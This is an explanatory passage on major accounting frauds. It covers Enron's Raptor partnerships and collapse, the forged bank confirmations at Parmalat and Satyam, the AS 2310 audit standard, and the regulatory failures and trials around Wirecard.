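The first Raptor used an entity called Talon, which Enron set up in April 2000. LJM2 put in $30m to meet the 3 per cent rule. Enron put in its own shares and rights to receive more. These were worth $537m at market prices, but were valued about 35 per cent lower because of a ban on selling them.

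By an unwritten understanding, Talon would not protect any investment until LJM2 had received $41m. Enron provided the money by paying Talon $41m for an option that would gain value only if Enron's own share price fell sharply. Talon paid LJM2 the $41m in August 2000. For accounting purposes this was a profit on LJM2's investment, so the original $30m still counted as at risk.

LJM2 put $30m into each of the four Raptors and soon received about $163m in total. In April 2001 Fastow told LJM2's investors that they had already had their "return of and on capital". If so, LJM2 had little reason to resist Enron's proposals. Enron and Talon agreed many of their contracts in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August. Shares of Avici Systems, in which Enron held a large stake, reached their highest price, $162.50, on 3 August. By the end of September they had dropped to $95, and the earlier date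 let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75m.

Raptors II and IV followed the same plan, but they held only conditional rights to Enron shares that Enron had arranged to receive from Whitewing in March 2003. If the share price was too low on the delivery date, the Raptors would receive no shares. A falling price would therefore reduce both the value of each share and the number they could expect to receive.

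Raptor III was meant to protect Enron's investment in New Power, an energy retailer that Enron had created. It held no Enron shares, and its main asset was New Power stock. If New Power's share price fell, Raptor III would owe Enron more while its own assets lost value. It acquired the stock on 27 September 2000 at $10.75 a share, eight days before New Power went public at $21. The shares closed at $27 on the first day, LJM2 took out $39.5m, and Enron locked in an accounting gain of about $370m. By mid-November New Power was trading below $10.

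By December 2000 the first and third Raptors owed more than they could pay. Enron had already promised to cover Talon's shortfall if Enron's shares fell below $81, so Enron was guaranteeing the company that was supposed to protect it. The ban on hedging the shares had justified their discount, and this promise undid much of that ban. At the end of the year Enron had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days, which avoided a loss in the 2000 accounts.

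The Raptors' shortfall reached $504m by the end of March 2001. Enron then agreed to supply them with up to another 30m of its own shares in exchange for more IOUs, and reported a loss of $36.6m instead of $504m. Powers and colleagues compared Enron's pre-tax profit with what it would have been without the Raptors, leaving out the cost of closing them.

| Quarter | Reported ($m) | Without the Raptors ($m) | Raptors' contribution ($m) |
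|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2000 | 364 | 295 | 69 |
| October–December 2000 | 286 | −176 | 462 |
| January–March 2001 | 536 | 281 | 255 |
| April–June 2001 | 530 | 490 | 40 |
| July–September 2001 | −210 | −461 | 251 |
| **Total** | **1,506** | **429** | **1,077** |

The Raptors supplied 72 per cent of the profit over the five quarters and turned a loss at the end of 2000 into a gain. The middle column is an estimate, because without the Raptors Enron might have limited its losses in some other way, such as by selling some of the investments earlier.

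### What Fastow earned

Fastow received at least $30m from the two LJM partnerships. His tax forms from the partnerships show that his capital in them grew by $15m in 1999 and $16m in 2000, and that he withdrew $18.7m in 2000. In May 2000 he told directors that he spent about three hours a week on LJM matters.

The money came largely from deals in which Fastow had influence on both sides. As Enron's chief financial officer, he knew which assets the company wanted to sell and how urgently. In at least 13 transactions with LJM2, the people negotiating for Enron reported to him directly or indirectly. When an Enron employee offered LJM2 $100,000 for its part in the Yosemite sale, Fastow called to complain that the employee was bargaining too hard. In July 2001 he sold his interest in LJM2 to Kopper, who resigned from Enron.

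### Which structures broke the rules

Chewco and Swap Sub clearly broke the accounting rules for keeping partnerships off Enron's balance sheet. Enron and Andersen both accepted in 2001 that neither partnership had enough outside equity, and Enron restated its accounts as a result.

The Raptors are less simple than Chewco because, on paper, each had the required 3 per cent of outside equity. Andersen had also approved the accounting and billed about $1.3m for its work on them. Powers and colleagues still thought the Raptors probably broke several rules. Enron was reporting income that depended almost entirely on the value of its own shares, and LJM2 had little left at risk once it had taken out its $41m. Andersen's staff had been in a position to understand all the critical features, so the firm could not plausibly claim that it had lacked a document, as it had claimed over Chewco.

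Powers and colleagues found no clear answer on whether Enron should have included the LJM partnerships in its accounts. Fastow managed both, but the other investors had some power over investments and, at LJM2, could vote to remove him. Whether the year-end sales broke the rules depends on the unwritten promises. The original JEDI partnership with CalPERS and the property leases were ordinary uses of the rules. Powers and colleagues did not examine whether Whitewing met the test for being left out of Enron's accounts.

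Batson, the bankruptcy examiner, looked at far more entities and was harsher. He concluded that Enron had used them to manipulate its accounts in breach of accounting rules. He also found enough evidence for a court to decide that Fastow, Glisan, McMahon and Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, had breached their duties to the company. Such a finding requires less evidence than proof of guilt. He estimated that legal challenges could return assets worth between $1.7bn and $2.1bn to Enron, partly on the ground that its supposed sales had not been true sales.

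### From disclosure to bankruptcy

Skilling resigned as chief executive in August 2001 and Kenneth Lay, the chairman, took the job back. By then the shares of both Enron and New Power had fallen further, and the Raptors were short by hundreds of millions of dollars again. In mid-September Causey set out the options, and Lay and the chief operating officer told him to close the Raptors. Enron closed them on 28 September, paying LJM2 another $35m.

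On 16 October Enron announced quarterly results that included an unexpected charge of $544m after tax for ending the Raptors. Lay told analysts the same day that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2bn. About $1bn of the fall came from a basic error. Enron had given the Raptors shares and share contracts in return for IOUs, and had counted the IOUs as an increase in its equity. Its equity should not have changed, because Enron had not yet been paid. The other $200m was the difference between the $1.9bn of IOUs that Enron cancelled and the $2.1bn of shares and contracts that it took back.

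Enron disclosed on 22 October that the SEC had asked for information. Two days later it put Fastow on leave, and on 28 October the board set up the committee that Powers came to lead. Meanwhile, after press reports, directors had asked for a briefing on Chewco, and the review that followed found the papers about the $6.6m. Staff showed them to Andersen, which sent Enron a formal notice of "possible illegal acts".

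On 8 November Enron said that it would restate its accounts back to 1997, consolidating Chewco, JEDI and Swap Sub.

| Year | Net income first reported ($m) | Reduction ($m) | Debt added ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

The debt figures are year-end balances, so they can't be added together. Enron remained profitable on paper in all four years, and the corrections cut its reported income by about a fifth. Enron might have survived that alone. But it also revealed for the first time that its finance chief had made more than $30m from the partnerships, and investors had no way to know what else the accounts left out.

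As the shares fell, more of Enron's debts came due. The company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, less than seven weeks after announcing the first charge. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, about $70bn of market value had disappeared.

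## How can cash that does not exist pass an audit?

At Parmalat and Satyam, the largest false figure was a simple bank balance, whereas Enron's false profits depended on forecasts and on contracts that took specialists months to understand. Yet Parmalat and Satyam received clean audit opinions for years, and their auditors had documents on file that appeared to prove the money was there.

### How a bank confirmation should work

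An auditor writes to the bank because the client's staff may have altered any statement they hand over. In the PCAOB's description, summarised on Jim Hamilton's blog (2023), the auditor chooses what to confirm and sends a request to the outside party that knows the answer. The bank looks up the balance and replies directly to the auditor. The client usually has to authorise the bank to answer, because the account is confidential, but should have no other role.

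The reply is worth more than a statement only because nobody at the company has handled it, so every handover is a weak point.

| Step | How a dishonest client can spoil it | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bank's address | Supplies a false address, fax number or email | Look up the bank independently |
| Sending the request | Offers to post it, then keeps it | Post it from the auditor's own office |
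| Getting the bank's answer | Persuades a bank employee to sign a false figure | Write to another office of the bank, or ask to see its records |
| Returning the reply | Forges a reply and hands it over | Accept replies only from the bank, and ring to check |

The figures in a forged bank confirmation letter give the auditor little help, because the forger knows what the books show and makes the letter match. Audit staff follow up on replies that disagree with the books and file those that agree. Letting the client handle the letters can also seem harmless, because the finance department knows the banks, may get quicker answers, and in most audits has nothing to hide.

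### Parmalat and its shell company

Parmalat had a real business selling milk in about thirty countries. *Corporate Governance Failures*, Storelli's 2005 law journal study, draws on the managers' testimony and puts Parmalat's true revenue for 2002 at €6.2bn, against the €7.7bn the company published. But years of acquisitions had left the group with heavy debts, its South American business was losing money, and its founder, Calisto Tanzi, was moving company funds to his family's tourism firms. Tanzi and his finance chief, Fausto Tonna, feared that lenders would stop lending if they saw the true accounts.

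Parmalat hid its losses in shell companies it owned. Suppose a distributor owes a Parmalat subsidiary €10m and will never pay. The subsidiary should write off the debt and report a €10m loss. Instead, it transfers the debt to a shell at full value and reports no loss. To cover up the worthless debts on the shells' books, Parmalat staff forged papers for deals that had supposedly brought in money. The accounts then had to show that money in a bank.

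From the late 1990s, Parmalat's main shell company was Bonlat Financing Corporation, in the Cayman Islands. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* (2004), Bonlat took over about €1.5bn of non-existent assets from older shells on the day Parmalat created it. By September 2003 the total was €8.6bn.

Parmalat's managers testified that forgery became routine. At the end of each quarter they estimated how much Bonlat had to cover, looked up the group's profit target and forged documents to match. One set recorded a $620m sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer via Singapore. Tonna later acknowledged that this was enough to make 60 gallons of milk for every Cuban. Anyone who read the invoice and knew Cuba's population could have worked this out.

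Tonna said that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random and produced the paperwork for its supposed account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. The account was said to hold €3.95bn in cash and securities at the end of 2002. Parmalat also claimed to have spent €2.9bn of spare cash buying back its own bonds, which let the group use money that did not exist to remove real debts from its balance sheet.

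### One letter, and two audit firms

The Italian member firm of Grant Thornton, an international accounting network, audited Bonlat. The firm relied on a forged confirmation when it approved the 2002 accounts, according to the SEC's *Complaint* of December 2003. Investors who sued Parmalat said the missing account made up almost 40 per cent of the group's assets, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

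*The Economist* reported in January 2004, in an article that the academic Viswanath reposted, that Grant Thornton had apparently relied on Parmalat's internal mail to deliver its confirmation letters. If so, the people who had invented the account could have answered the request themselves without it ever leaving the building.

An Italian law of 1998 required listed companies to change their external auditor every nine years, so that the new auditor would have no past work to defend. Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton as Parmalat's chief auditor in 1999, but Parmalat got around the law by keeping Grant Thornton on for most of its offshore companies, including Bonlat, where a new auditor mattered most. Deloitte gave its opinion on the whole group and relied on Grant Thornton's work for those companies.

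Parmalat executives testified that this was deliberate. Luciano Del Soldato, a later finance chief, said that two Grant Thornton partners had advised setting up Bonlat to replace the older shells. Parmalat's new management later sued, calling the partners "active conspirators", according to Accounting Today's *Parmalat Sues GTI, Deloitte*. One of them, Lorenzo Penca, head of the Italian firm, had told the press, "If anything, it was we who were victims of grave fraud," according to the Taipei Times (2003).

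Storelli advises caution about the executives' testimony, since they had taken part in the fraud and gained by sharing the blame. The forged letter does not show whether the partners were deceived, because even if they knew of the fraud, they would have needed a letter in the file for Deloitte, the regulator or a colleague who opened it.

### The missed bond payment

In autumn 2003 Deloitte refused to approve Parmalat's half-year accounts, partly because Parmalat could not verify about €500m that it claimed to hold in Epicurum, a Cayman investment fund. Under pressure from Consob, Italy's securities regulator, Parmalat promised to withdraw the money. In early December it announced that it could not, and it failed to repay a €150m bond on time, although it had reported around €4bn in cash.

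On 9 December Tanzi and his son Stefano met a New York private equity firm to discuss selling the company. When someone from the firm remarked on how much cash the accounts showed, Stefano Tanzi replied that it was not there. The firm told the Tanzis that they would have to disclose this publicly, and ended the talks when they refused.

Consob meanwhile pressed Grant Thornton to ask Bank of America about the account. The bank replied in a three-line fax that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the confirmation dated 6 March 2003 was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. Parmalat made this public on 19 December and filed for bankruptcy five days later.

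The group's debt turned out to be at least €14.3bn, against the €6.4bn it had reported. Enrico Bondi, who ran the company after the collapse, estimated that €5.3bn of the borrowed money had gone on interest and fees, €3.8bn on acquisitions and €1.6bn on operating losses, and that about €2.3bn had been siphoned off. An Italian court sentenced Tanzi to 18 years in prison, of which he served a little over two before moving to house arrest, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that acted for investors.

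### Satyam's confession

Satyam's auditor never sent a request like that last one. The fraud ended on 7 January 2009, when the founder and chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed in a letter to his board. He gave figures for 30 September 2008 and the quarter ending that day.

| Satyam | In the accounts | According to Raju |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and bank balances | ₹53.6bn | ₹3.2bn |
| Revenue for the quarter | ₹27.0bn | ₹21.1bn |
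| Operating profit for the quarter | ₹6.5bn | ₹0.6bn |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 24% | 3% |

The missing ₹50.4bn was worth about $1bn. The accounts also included ₹3.8bn of interest due on deposits that did not exist. Raju wrote that a marginal gap between real and reported profit had grown over several years until he could not close it. He said it was "like riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without being eaten". Shortly before he wrote this, he had tried to replace the false assets with real ones by having Satyam buy two companies linked to his family, but shareholders objected.

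Satyam's managers entered invoices for work the company had not done and forged bank statements to show that the customers had paid. Without the forged payments, unpaid bills would have piled up, as they would for a finance director who invented a customer but no payments.

Raju's account also needs some caution, because he had reasons to protect others when he wrote that no director had known. In April 2015 a court in Hyderabad convicted him and nine other people, including two partners from the audit firm, and they appealed.

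### What Satyam's auditors did with the confirmations

Satyam's auditors belonged to PW India, the Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers. The SEC found that the audit team had lost control of the confirmations for cash and customers' debts. The team relied on Satyam's managers to supply the banks' replies, and the managers used those replies to cover up the false balance. According to the SEC's order, which TaxGuru quotes, teams across PW India "routinely relinquished control" of sending and receiving cash confirmations, and rarely, if ever, questioned the replies that clients gave them.

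Satyam's auditors understood how to test the cash, but their procedure violated both their own audit plan and the PCAOB's standard, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Charges PwC Affiliates with Aiding Satyam Accounting Fraud*. The PCAOB (2011) also found that the firms' quality control had failed to notice this general practice. Reviewers may not have objected because the practice was common enough to look normal.

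The SEC fined the five affiliates $6m and the PCAOB fined them another $1.5m. This was the largest combined penalty the two had imposed on a foreign accounting firm at the time. The regulators also restricted the firms' audit work and required an independent monitor.

### The Indian case against Price Waterhouse

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), took until January 2018 to act against Price Waterhouse. It barred Price Waterhouse from auditing listed companies for two years and ordered it to give up the ₹131m (about $2m) that its Bangalore firm had earned from the audit, plus interest. SEBI inferred gross negligence from the failure to seek outside confirmation of bank balances and to detect the fake invoices, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *SAT overturns SEBI order against Price Waterhouse*. BloombergQuint's *The Undoing of Price Waterhouse in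 the Satyam Scam Case* reports that SEBI applied the ban to the whole network because investors had trusted the shared name.

In September 2019 the Securities Appellate Tribunal threw out the ban. It found no "shred of evidence" that the auditors had colluded with Satyam's management, according to Outlook Business' *SAT Gives Major Relief To PwC In Satyam Computers' Audit Case* (2019). It also held that negligence cannot prove fraud and that only the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, the profession's own body, may discipline auditors for poor work. The tribunal called the ban "clearly punitive", according to The Hindu, but upheld part of the order to repay fees.

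SEBI appealed to the Supreme Court. In November 2019, according to Modak's *PwC-Satyam case*, the court suspended the tribunal's finding that SEBI had no power to bar auditors. The suspension was interim and did not decide the appeal. The ban remained overturned, but SEBI could again claim the power to impose one.

The American and Indian rulings do not conflict on the facts. Both the SEC and the tribunal treated the firm's handling of the confirmations as an audit failure, and neither needed to find that the firm knew of the fraud. The rulings differ on who may punish such a failure and how severely.

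### What the complexity added

Parmalat and Satyam each reported cash that was more than nine-tenths false, and both used office equipment to support the figures. When Grant Thornton finally asked Bank of America directly about Parmalat's balance, the bank's fax exposed the fraud, which is strong evidence that asking earlier would have worked. It is a safe inference that a direct question would also have worked at Satyam, since Raju admitted that the balances did not exist.

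Satyam recorded its false cash in its own name, without using an offshore shell or a second audit firm. The deception therefore did not require complexity, but at Parmalat complexity affected who could discover it. Bonlat had no real customers or business that might have contradicted its books. Deloitte was responsible for auditing the group accounts, but it saw Bonlat's balance only through Grant Thornton's work and would have had to reopen that firm's audit to test it. When Deloitte had to judge the Epicurum investment for itself, it refused to sign. The division of audit work does not fully excuse Deloitte, however, because its Italian firm had received warnings about Bonlat from Deloitte offices abroad.

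A telephone call to the bank might not have exposed the fraud. If Tonna had expected Grant Thornton to call, he would have prepared for it, perhaps by paying a bank employee to lie. But that would have cost money and created a witness, whereas the auditors at both companies left open the cheapest way to deceive them.

### AS 2310, the new American rule

For decades, auditors of American-listed companies followed a confirmation standard from 1991, which the PCAOB took over in 2003. The PCAOB first considered updating it in 2009, according to Journal of Accountancy's *New PCAOB standard addresses confirmation in the audit* (2023). The 1991 standard required auditors to keep control of their confirmation requests and the replies, which is why American regulators could punish PW India for breaking it. But it focused on money owed by customers and did not specifically require auditors to confirm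 cash.

The replacement standard, AS 2310, requires auditors to confirm cash held by a third party, such as a bank, or to get equally reliable evidence by looking directly at the third party's records. For example, an auditor can view the account on the bank's own system. A statement supplied by the client is not enough.

AS 2310 requires the auditor to choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. It also limits "negative" confirmations, which ask the bank or customer to answer only if it disagrees. A request that the client threw away would then look the same as agreement, and the standard does not accept negative confirmations alone as sufficient evidence. If confirmation produces no reliable evidence, the auditor must use other procedures, and the SEC notes that the standard gives examples. Because many confirmations now pass through electronic services, auditors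 must also consider whether someone could intercept or alter a message.

The PCAOB adopted AS 2310 in September 2023, and the SEC approved it that December. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so most companies that use the calendar year were first audited under it for their 2025 accounts.

The rule would have covered Satyam, whose shares traded in New York, but probably not Parmalat, which sold its American bonds privately. It is weakest when an outside party itself sends a false reply, which is more likely when the auditor accepts a trustee's word instead of the bank's, as Wirecard's auditor did.

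## How did Wirecard survive years of public accusations?

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites from Aschheim, near Munich. The Financial Times (FT) first questioned its accounts in April 2015, and the company lasted another five years. In that time it joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, and the accounting firm EY gave clean opinions on its accounts for every year up to 2018.

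### Card payments and the Asian partners

When a shopper pays by card, the bank that issued the card sends the money through a network such as Visa to the shop's "acquirer". The acquirer is a bank that collects card payments for the shop and passes the money on after taking a fee. A payment processor supplies the technical links between them. Wirecard was both acquirer and processor in Europe, where it owned a bank with Visa and Mastercard licences.

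Wirecard said it had no licence to act as an acquirer outside the EU, so it referred merchants there to local partners, known as third-party acquirers. The largest were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines, according to FT reporting cited in ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), the EU securities regulator's review of how the German authorities had handled Wirecard. On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

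| Wirecard's published accounts (€m) | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 272 | 601 | 2,016 |
| Net profit | 54 | 108 | 347 |
| Cash at year end | 185 | 695 | 2,720 |

### How a partner's statement became cash

In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees management in a German company, hired KPMG, a rival of EY, to investigate the accusations. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains how Wirecard recorded the partners' business.

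Suppose merchants pay €100m in fees in one quarter and the partner's commission is €60m. Wirecard would count the whole €100m as its own revenue, arguing that it controlled the customer relationships, and treat the €60m as a cost. The partner would then owe it €40m. Most of this money supposedly went into accounts run by a trustee, someone who holds money on another's behalf. It was security for Wirecard's promise to cover the partners' losses if, for example, a merchant went bust and its customers wanted refunds.

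| Step | What Wirecard recorded (€m) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Partner reports the quarter's business | Revenue 100, cost 60, partner owes 40 | Partner's emailed statement |
| Partner pays into the trust account | Partner owes 0, cash up by 40 | Trustee's letter giving the new balance |

The trustee's letters gave only a total, and Wirecard booked each increase as one sum, so nobody could match a payment to a particular debt. Wirecard's books also showed the profit being collected as cash, as Satyam's had.

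Wirecard's records showed partners paying about €1bn into the trust accounts from 2016 to 2018. KPMG could trace only a separate €85m, which two of the partners had paid into Wirecard's own bank. In 2018 Wirecard gave those two partners unsecured credit lines worth €250m, about three times what they had paid in.

### What EY accepted

EY relied on the trustee to confirm the money held in trust. KPMG found that Wirecard's books agreed with the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY. KPMG also asked for statements or confirmations from the bank itself for the three years it examined, but received none.

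The trustee was outside the company, but Wirecard had appointed it, and KPMG saw no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's finances, reliability or possible conflicts of interest.

After the collapse, a committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, hired Martin Wambach and a team from the audit firm Rödl & Partner to review EY's audits. The team examined 90 gigabytes of EY's data, according to Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*. The authorities classified Wambach's report, but a person familiar with it described its contents in BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*. It listed about eleven occasions when EY failed to take steps to uncover the fraud. EY relied on Wirecard's oral and written statements instead of getting evidence from neutral parties such as banks. Wambach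 also thought that the auditors would have been more critical if they had compared the third-party business with known patterns of fraud.

According to a Bundestag document, the committee later asked his team whether EY's files had contained a 2016 balance confirmation with visibly manipulated signatures. If they had, EY's staff could have noticed the manipulation just by looking closely at the letter.

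EY could not easily argue that Wirecard's third-party business was too complicated to understand. According to findings quoted by European Investors, a shareholders' group, EY had written a paper that described it fully and accurately and proposed counting the whole fee as revenue. The committee concluded that EY could and should have checked whether the business really worked that way, and that it had seriously neglected essential audit procedures.

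### The first accusations, 2015 to 2018

The FT's Alphaville blog began a series called *House of Wirecard* in April 2015. It reported that debts seemed to be missing from the accounts of Wirecard's subsidiaries. That autumn Wirecard agreed to pay €340m for a group of Indian payment businesses, and the blog noted that a valuation a year earlier had put the key assets at €46m. In 2018 the FT reported that a fund in Mauritius had bought the main business for $37m six weeks before selling it to Wirecard, along with a loss-making chain of currency kiosks, for $326m. The FT suspected "round-tripping", in which a company sends money to an outsider who returns it as payment for supposed sales.

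In February 2016 Zatarra, a research firm that had never published before, accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded a month later by investigating short sellers, investors who profit if a share price falls, on suspicion of using the report to manipulate the market. BaFin had some grounds for suspicion, because Zatarra was unknown and most of its material dated from 2006 to 2010. But an accuser who stands to profit may still be right, and only an examination of the accounts could show whether Zatarra was.

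In Germany, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) was mainly responsible for examining listed companies' accounts. It had about 15 accounting specialists and a budget of roughly €6.2m a year, paid for by those companies. BaFin, the financial regulator, could ask FREP to examine a company, and could take over the examination if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

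FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had chosen by rotation. BaFin sent FREP a press article about the Zatarra claims, and in September 2016 a whistle-blower wrote to FREP about the money owed in Wirecard's acquiring business. FREP closed the examination that December after finding no sign of error. When the German business monthly Manager Magazin raised further doubts two months later, BaFin asked whether they changed FREP's view. FREP replied that it had already considered all the information it had.

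ESMA thought FREP should have been more sceptical and focused on the items that mattered most to Wirecard's business, including money owed by customers. FREP did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 before the scandal of 2019, and BaFin did not ask it to. Wirecard joined the DAX in September 2018.

### 2019, the short-selling ban and the complaint against journalists

On 30 January 2019 the FT reported that a senior Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged and backdated contracts. A whistle-blower had given the paper a preliminary report by Rajah & Tann, the Singapore law firm Wirecard had hired to investigate. The lawyers had found evidence of falsified invoices.

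Two days later BaFin began investigating possible market manipulation through a "short attack" on Wirecard. On 15 February it asked FREP to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. On 18 February it banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months, with ESMA's approval. On 10 April it filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists, alleging market manipulation.

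BaFin had asked a small panel to examine Wirecard's accounts, which would take months, but its measures against the company's critics were quick and public. Investors could easily have taken those measures as a sign that BaFin believed Wirecard.

Wirecard announced in March that Rajah & Tann had finished its work and that the errors came to €1.5m of the group's 2017 revenue, about a thousandth of the total. The FT then investigated the third-party business, and its reporters found that partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines were tiny or did not exist. On 24 April it reported that, according to Wirecard's internal documents, three partners had supplied 95 per cent of the company's 2016 operating profit before depreciation. Wirecard published its 2018 accounts the next day, with a clean opinion from EY.

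According to the documents, Al Alam had supposedly handled €4.2bn of payments in 2016 and earned Wirecard a profit of €173m, or about 4 per cent of the money handled. Wirecard earned only about 0.2 per cent on its other €58bn or so of payments. Payments for gambling and pornography sites were central to Wirecard's business, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, and such sites often pay higher fees because more of their customers dispute the charges. That might account for some of the difference, but a profit margin about eighteen times as high called for strong evidence.

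In October the FT published the names of 34 clients whose payments Al Alam had supposedly processed. Eight had shut down before Wirecard recorded business under their names in 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of Al Alam. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of merchants, each containing hundreds of genuine customers. Nobody outside the company could disprove this without a list of those customers. KPMG asked for the list for 2016 to 2018 but never received it.

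### Six months with KPMG

Days after Wirecard hired KPMG, FREP decided to wait for KPMG's findings before finishing its own examination. Meanwhile, Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews and took months to deliver some documents. Its management board kept no minutes, and its partners would not cooperate fully. The trustee had ended its contract in late 2019 and stopped answering Wirecard's requests.

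A new trustee, an Asian law firm, had supposedly moved the money to two other banks. Wirecard told the FT in December 2019 that the trust accounts were in its own name, but the bank statements KPMG received were in the new trustee's name and did not mention Wirecard. When KPMG's staff visited one of the banks in March 2020, a branch employee told them that the money belonged to Wirecard. EY then supplied scans of letters from both banks that also named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG wanted confirmation directly from the department at each bank that normally answers such requests, but was told that the pandemic had delayed it.

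Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million records of card transactions for December 2019, and the totals agreed with the partners' statements to within 0.017 per cent. This looked reassuring, but the totals would match just as closely if the same people had invented both the records and the statements. Antenne Bayern's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that the presiding judge at the later criminal trial said there was no indication that the third-party business had existed.

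The main check on the partners' figures was a quarterly meeting, and Wirecard had told KPMG that it kept no formal minutes of these meetings before 2018. On 23 April 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report, EY gave KPMG minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG did not test whether the documents it received in those last days were authentic.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the third-party revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. It also doubted that Wirecard should have counted the trust money as cash, even if the money was real, because it was tied up as security for the partners.

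Wirecard presented this result as an acquittal. On 28 April 2020 it told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery (Wirecard, 2020). A few days later, its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. But KPMG had stated that its work was not an audit and gave no assurance about the accounts.

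BaFin opened an investigation into Wirecard's announcements the day after the report came out, and on 2 June it filed a criminal complaint alleging that the company had misled investors. Yet in May it had twice decided that there were no substantial doubts about FREP's examination, which had been going on for more than a year.

### The banks' answer

EY still had to approve the 2019 accounts. On 16 June 2020 it told Wirecard that the banks supposed to hold €1.9bn had said the confirmations for the money were forged. EY also reported the false confirmations to BaFin, according to the government's answer to Fabio De Masi, a member of parliament. On 22 June Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

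As at Parmalat, the fraud collapsed when the banks denied holding the money. EY deserves some credit for reporting the forgery promptly. It could have insisted on a direct reply from the banks in earlier years too, though it might have needed the trustee's permission. A refusal would have been a reason to withhold a clean opinion.

### Why the regulators did not find the fraud

FREP and BaFin waited until late October 2019 to extend the examination of Wirecard's 2018 half-year accounts to its third-party business, although the FT had raised serious doubts about that business in March. ESMA did not blame a shortage of staff or skill. The FREP team for those accounts had an average of 24 years' experience, and the team that examined the 2014 accounts had an average of 26. Two panel members who worked on Wirecard had also attended a course on fraud awareness.

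The division of work between FREP and BaFin made the problem worse. They disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud, and confidentiality rules limited what they could tell each other. Even within BaFin, the accounting team did not always know about press reports that had sent Wirecard's shares down sharply. ESMA also thought the two bodies might lack the legal powers to get the evidence they needed to report a suspected crime.

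ESMA also found possible conflicts of interest. Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not have full information about its employees' shareholdings. BaFin had also reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting, but ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions. The reviewers tried to avoid hindsight bias, although they already knew that the critics had been right.

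The parliamentary inquiry, which ended in June 2021, blamed EY and the finance minister, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021).

### Sanctions and civil claims

In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, Apas, banned EY from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany for two years. It also fined the firm and five current and former employees up to €500,000 each, according to The Irish Times (2023), citing people familiar with the decision. Apas did not decide whether EY had acted deliberately or negligently, which left open an important question for lawsuits against the firm. EY said it had cooperated fully and learned lessons. By then it had lost large audit clients including Commerzbank, the fund manager DWS and the state-owned bank KfW.

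Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued former managers for damages. In September 2024 a Munich court ordered three of them, including the former chief executive Markus Braun, to pay €140m plus interest, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. The judges found them negligent over an unsecured €100m loan to a borrower already behind on an earlier loan, and over a €100m bond purchase made without the financial checks that lawyers had advised. The court had already ordered Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer, to pay the same amount after he failed to defend the claim.

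The court found that the supervisory board had also breached its duties, but it did not hold the board's members liable, partly because the managers had ignored the board's instructions before. The judges were therefore not certain that better supervision would have stopped the deals.

Jaffé may recover little even with judgments in his favour. Baker McKenzie highly doubts that the managers' assets will cover the damages, and their liability insurance does not pay for intentional crimes. Vindobona's *Wirecard Scandal* (2025) reports Jaffé's estimate that Wirecard used up €1.1bn over the years. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24bn, according to Kurier, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has rejected shareholders' claims for damages.

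### The trial in Munich

Braun has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, and Stephan von Erffa, its former chief accountant. Prosecutors accuse them of falsifying accounts, organised fraud, market manipulation and breach of trust. They allege that the defendants invented sales and profits for years to obtain bank loans for a company that was losing money. They put the damage at €3bn, while the judges are using a figure of at least €747m for sentencing, according to Kurier.

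No one at the trial disputes that a huge fraud took place. Bellenhaus has confessed and described Wirecard's figures as "synthetic fictions", according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP* (2026). Von Erffa denies taking part. He turned down an offer of a six- to eight-year sentence in return for a confession, according to Söller, in *Wirecard-Prozess*.

Braun says the third-party business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. He points out that he had put most of his fortune into Wirecard shares, which he says he would not have done had he known the business was invented. His lawyer also cites the failure of EY and BaFin to notice anything wrong.

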